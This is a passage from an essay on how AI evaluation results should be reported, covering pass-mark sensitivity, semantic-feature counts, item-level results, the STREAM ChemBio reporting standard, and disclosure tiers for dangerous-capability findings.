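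- The description of the input must be right for at least 80 percent of prompts that should activate the feature, and for at least 80 percent of similar prompts that should not.
- The description of the output must score at least 0.5. The score rewards it for covering promoted tokens and penalises it for covering suppressed ones.
- A language model must rate the relation between the two at 4 or more out of 5.

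Eight percent of the agent's first attempts at 250 features reached all three marks, and 80 percent did after revision. The researchers then tried three values for each mark. Revision raised the pass rate in all 27 combinations, by 6.4 to 72.0 percentage points. The table shows what happens when only one mark changes.

| Pass marks | First attempts that passed | Revised explanations that passed | Gain in points |
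|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.0% | 80.0% | 72.0 |
| Input 0.7 instead of 0.8 | 8.0% | 80.0% | 72.0 |
| Input 0.9 instead of 0.8 | 6.4% | 49.6% | 43.2 |
| Output 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 11.2% | 80.8% | 69.6 |
| Output 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 4.4% | 62.8% | 58.4 |
| Rating 3 instead of 4 | 10.4% | 80.0% | 69.6 |
| Rating 5 instead of 4 | 3.2% | 16.4% | 13.2 |

No combination gives a larger gain than the original marks, probably because the agent stops revising once an explanation reaches them, so many explanations only just pass. An agent that aimed for a rating of 5 might gain more than 13.2 points at that mark. The evidence that revision helps is strong, but the figure of 72 points depends on testing the explanations against the marks the agent was trying to reach.

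Lowering the input mark from 0.8 to 0.7 made no difference, and probably could not have made any. The published averages suggest that the input scores come in steps of 0.2, as they would with five prompts of each kind. If so, any score that reaches 0.7 also reaches 0.8, and the 27 combinations contain at most 18 different rules.

The paper gives individual results only for the seven combinations in the table, so readers cannot tell which combination produced the 6.4-point gain. With the scores for each of the 250 features, they could test any combination. The choice of grader also matters, since a second language model that repeated the ratings agreed with the first on only 80.4 percent of the pass decisions.

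### How many features are semantic?

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted how many features have a clear meaning. They called a feature semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling and close together in the model's internal representation, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. All three measures vary smoothly, with no gap to suggest a natural cut-off. They therefore set each cut-off at the 50th percentile of one layer and applied it to every other layer, then repeated the count with stricter and looser percentiles.

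| Percentile | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th (loosest) | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 40th | 32.3% | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| 50th (original) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 60th | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| 75th (strictest) | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The share of semantic features in Gemma-2-2B ranges from a tenth to a half, depending on the percentile. The pattern across layers is much more stable. At every percentile tested, the order of the layers correlated at 0.95 or more with the original order. In the Gemma models, the share is high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle, while in Llama it climbs from near zero to over 50 percent.

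Liu and Deng also tried a second definition, based on the tokens that activate a feature. Results under this definition depend more on the cut-off. At the 50th percentile, Gemma-2-2B's share of semantic features is almost three times Llama's (24.7 versus 8.9 percent), but at the 75th it is slightly smaller (2.7 versus 3.2 percent). If a paper reported only one of these percentiles, its choice would determine which model ranked higher.

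As a check, a language model judged whether each feature's tokens shared a meaning, and it usually agreed with the classification. However, the check covered only features that had passed all three cut-offs or failed all three. Features that passed only one or two are the most likely to be classified differently if the percentile changes, so the check supports the three measures but not the choice of the 50th percentile.

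### When totals are not enough

The planning trial's totals are enough because each person took part once. When two models answer the same questions, readers also need to know which questions each model got right. Suppose one model answers 83 percent of 500 questions correctly and another answers 87 percent. If the second model gets every question right that the first does, plus 20 more, the 95 percent interval for its lead runs from 2.3 to 5.7 points. If the two models never miss the same question, the interval runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points. The totals are the same in both cases, but only the first shows a clear lead.

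Overall scores can also hide which groups the errors affect. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90 percent accuracy. It misclassified 34.7 percent of women with darker skin but only 0.8 percent of men with lighter skin. Burnell and co-authors want researchers to break results down by relevant features and to publish the result for every test item. They cite an analysis in which only 4 percent of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Outsiders can sometimes rerun a test, but this is getting more expensive, and many companies restrict access to their best models.

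Item-level results also make better statistical methods possible. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe a mixed-model method that can estimate how hard each question is and how well each AI system performs. In tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, found the method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

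### What STREAM asks of biological and chemical evaluations

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed the most detailed reporting standard for dangerous capabilities, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with advice from 23 experts. Its 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks cover the threat that a test relates to, the questions and grading, how the evaluators got the model to perform at its best, the results and their uncertainty, human baselines, and the interpretation. For each criterion, a report scores 1 for full compliance, 0.5 for partial compliance and 0 otherwise.

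To get full marks on the criterion for cut-offs, a report has to state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, justify them, and disclose whether the evaluators set them before the test. In the standard's invented example, a score below 60 percent is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting, because novices reach 60 percent on a test that is easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60 percent or more is only weak evidence for the capability, so further tests are needed.

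Another criterion is whether the report states what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. Developers usually combine many tests, so readers who know every cut-off may still be unable to reproduce that conclusion.

STREAM measures only how well developers report an evaluation. A badly designed test with a poorly chosen cut-off can score full marks if the report describes it completely. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

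Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they invited the companies to comment on the scores. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. For their best-reported tests, the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. In the overall tally, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report included an example question, a full account of how the evaluators prompted the model, or specific conditions that would have changed its conclusions.

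Some omissions greatly changed how the results looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although on one test the experts had answered a harder version. In OpenAI's report, o3 showed no improvement over the earlier o1 on virology questions with a single correct answer, where both scored 59 percent. On the version that the test's designers recommend, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

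These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. They are also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving.

### Official guidance in 2026

In January 2026, NIST sought public comment on a draft guide to automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. In July, the AAIMES Network, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope. Evaluators therefore still need other guidance on choosing a cut-off.

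*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), a member of the network, gives more specific advice on reporting. It recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, along with the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. For a score of 83 out of 100, it gives an interval of 74 to 89 percent. It warns that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer one. This caution is useful, but it doesn't work well as a rule, because two models' intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference between them clearly excludes zero, as in the example with 500 questions.

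### Should the numbers replace the verdict?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and an interval of 3 to 27 points doesn't settle that. A cut-off also commits the developer to act on a bad result, which a list of estimates does not. These are good reasons to keep cut-offs, but not to leave out the data. Because Anthropic published the average scores from its 2025 trial and not just the verdict, outsiders could work out that no model could have reached the fivefold uplift it had set as a danger level.

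Readers may also choose whichever standard suits them. A company could cite the planning trial's ratio, which is below 2, while a critic could cite its p-value, which is below 0.05. But if researchers withhold the numbers, only they can make that choice, and fixed lines have not stopped them from making it. Patra and Jha cite a study of biomedical abstracts that report p-values, which found that 96 percent included at least one of 0.05 or less. In psychology, 96 percent of standard articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of Registered Reports. The two kinds may test different sorts of hypothesis, but selective reporting probably explains part of the gap.

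If researchers first state the verdict under their planned cut-off and then show the results under others, readers have less room to pick the cut-off that suits them. Anyone who proposes a different cut-off should do the same. For instance, a critic who prefers a ratio of 1.5 should also report that the result fails at 2.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

Some evaluation details, such as questions about making weapons or prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, could help an attacker. Publishing scores and cut-offs is usually much less dangerous. Knowing that a model needs 80 percent to pass a virology test does not help anyone make a virus, although a very high score might attract people who want to misuse the model. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds from the public but shares them with partners.

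*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, suggests three levels of disclosure. Developers would publish their main findings, the method of analysis and the study's limitations. They would share full threat models and detailed interpretations only within trusted networks. The most restricted level, private disclosure, covers training data, private datasets and specific vulnerabilities. The level for some items could depend on the results.

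STREAM allows developers to omit sensitive details without losing marks if an independent body has seen them and the report includes a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but it could confirm when the developer set a withheld threshold, whether the model crossed it, and whether the verdict would change if it were 10 percent higher or lower, without revealing the threshold itself.

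Publishing test questions also lets developers train models on them, which makes later scores unreliable. Evaluators can avoid this by giving each question an anonymous label and publishing only the labels and whether each model answered correctly. Readers can still recalculate a paired comparison from these results.

### The minimum a report should contain

To let readers recompute its verdict and test other cut-offs, a report should contain at least:

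- the decision rule, including what the researchers measured, the cut-off and the reason for it, what follows from a pass or a fail, and when they set the rule;
- the number of successes and the sample size for every group, control and human baseline, or the average, standard deviation and sample size if the outcome is a score;
- what each count refers to, such as a person, a question or a run, and how many attempts each one allowed;
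- results for each item under anonymous labels, with a note of which items come from the same source;
- an interval for the difference, and the formula behind it;
- every outcome and comparison that the researchers tested, any cases they excluded, and any correction for multiple tests;
- the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the grader and its instructions;
- the verdict under at least one stricter and one looser cut-off;
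- a description of anything withheld, and the name of whoever checked it.

If a study has room for only one kind of result, it should report the counts. Readers can use them to calculate a difference, a ratio, a p-value or an interval, but they cannot recover the counts from "a 1.6-fold uplift", which could mean 48 successes against 30 or 8 against 5.
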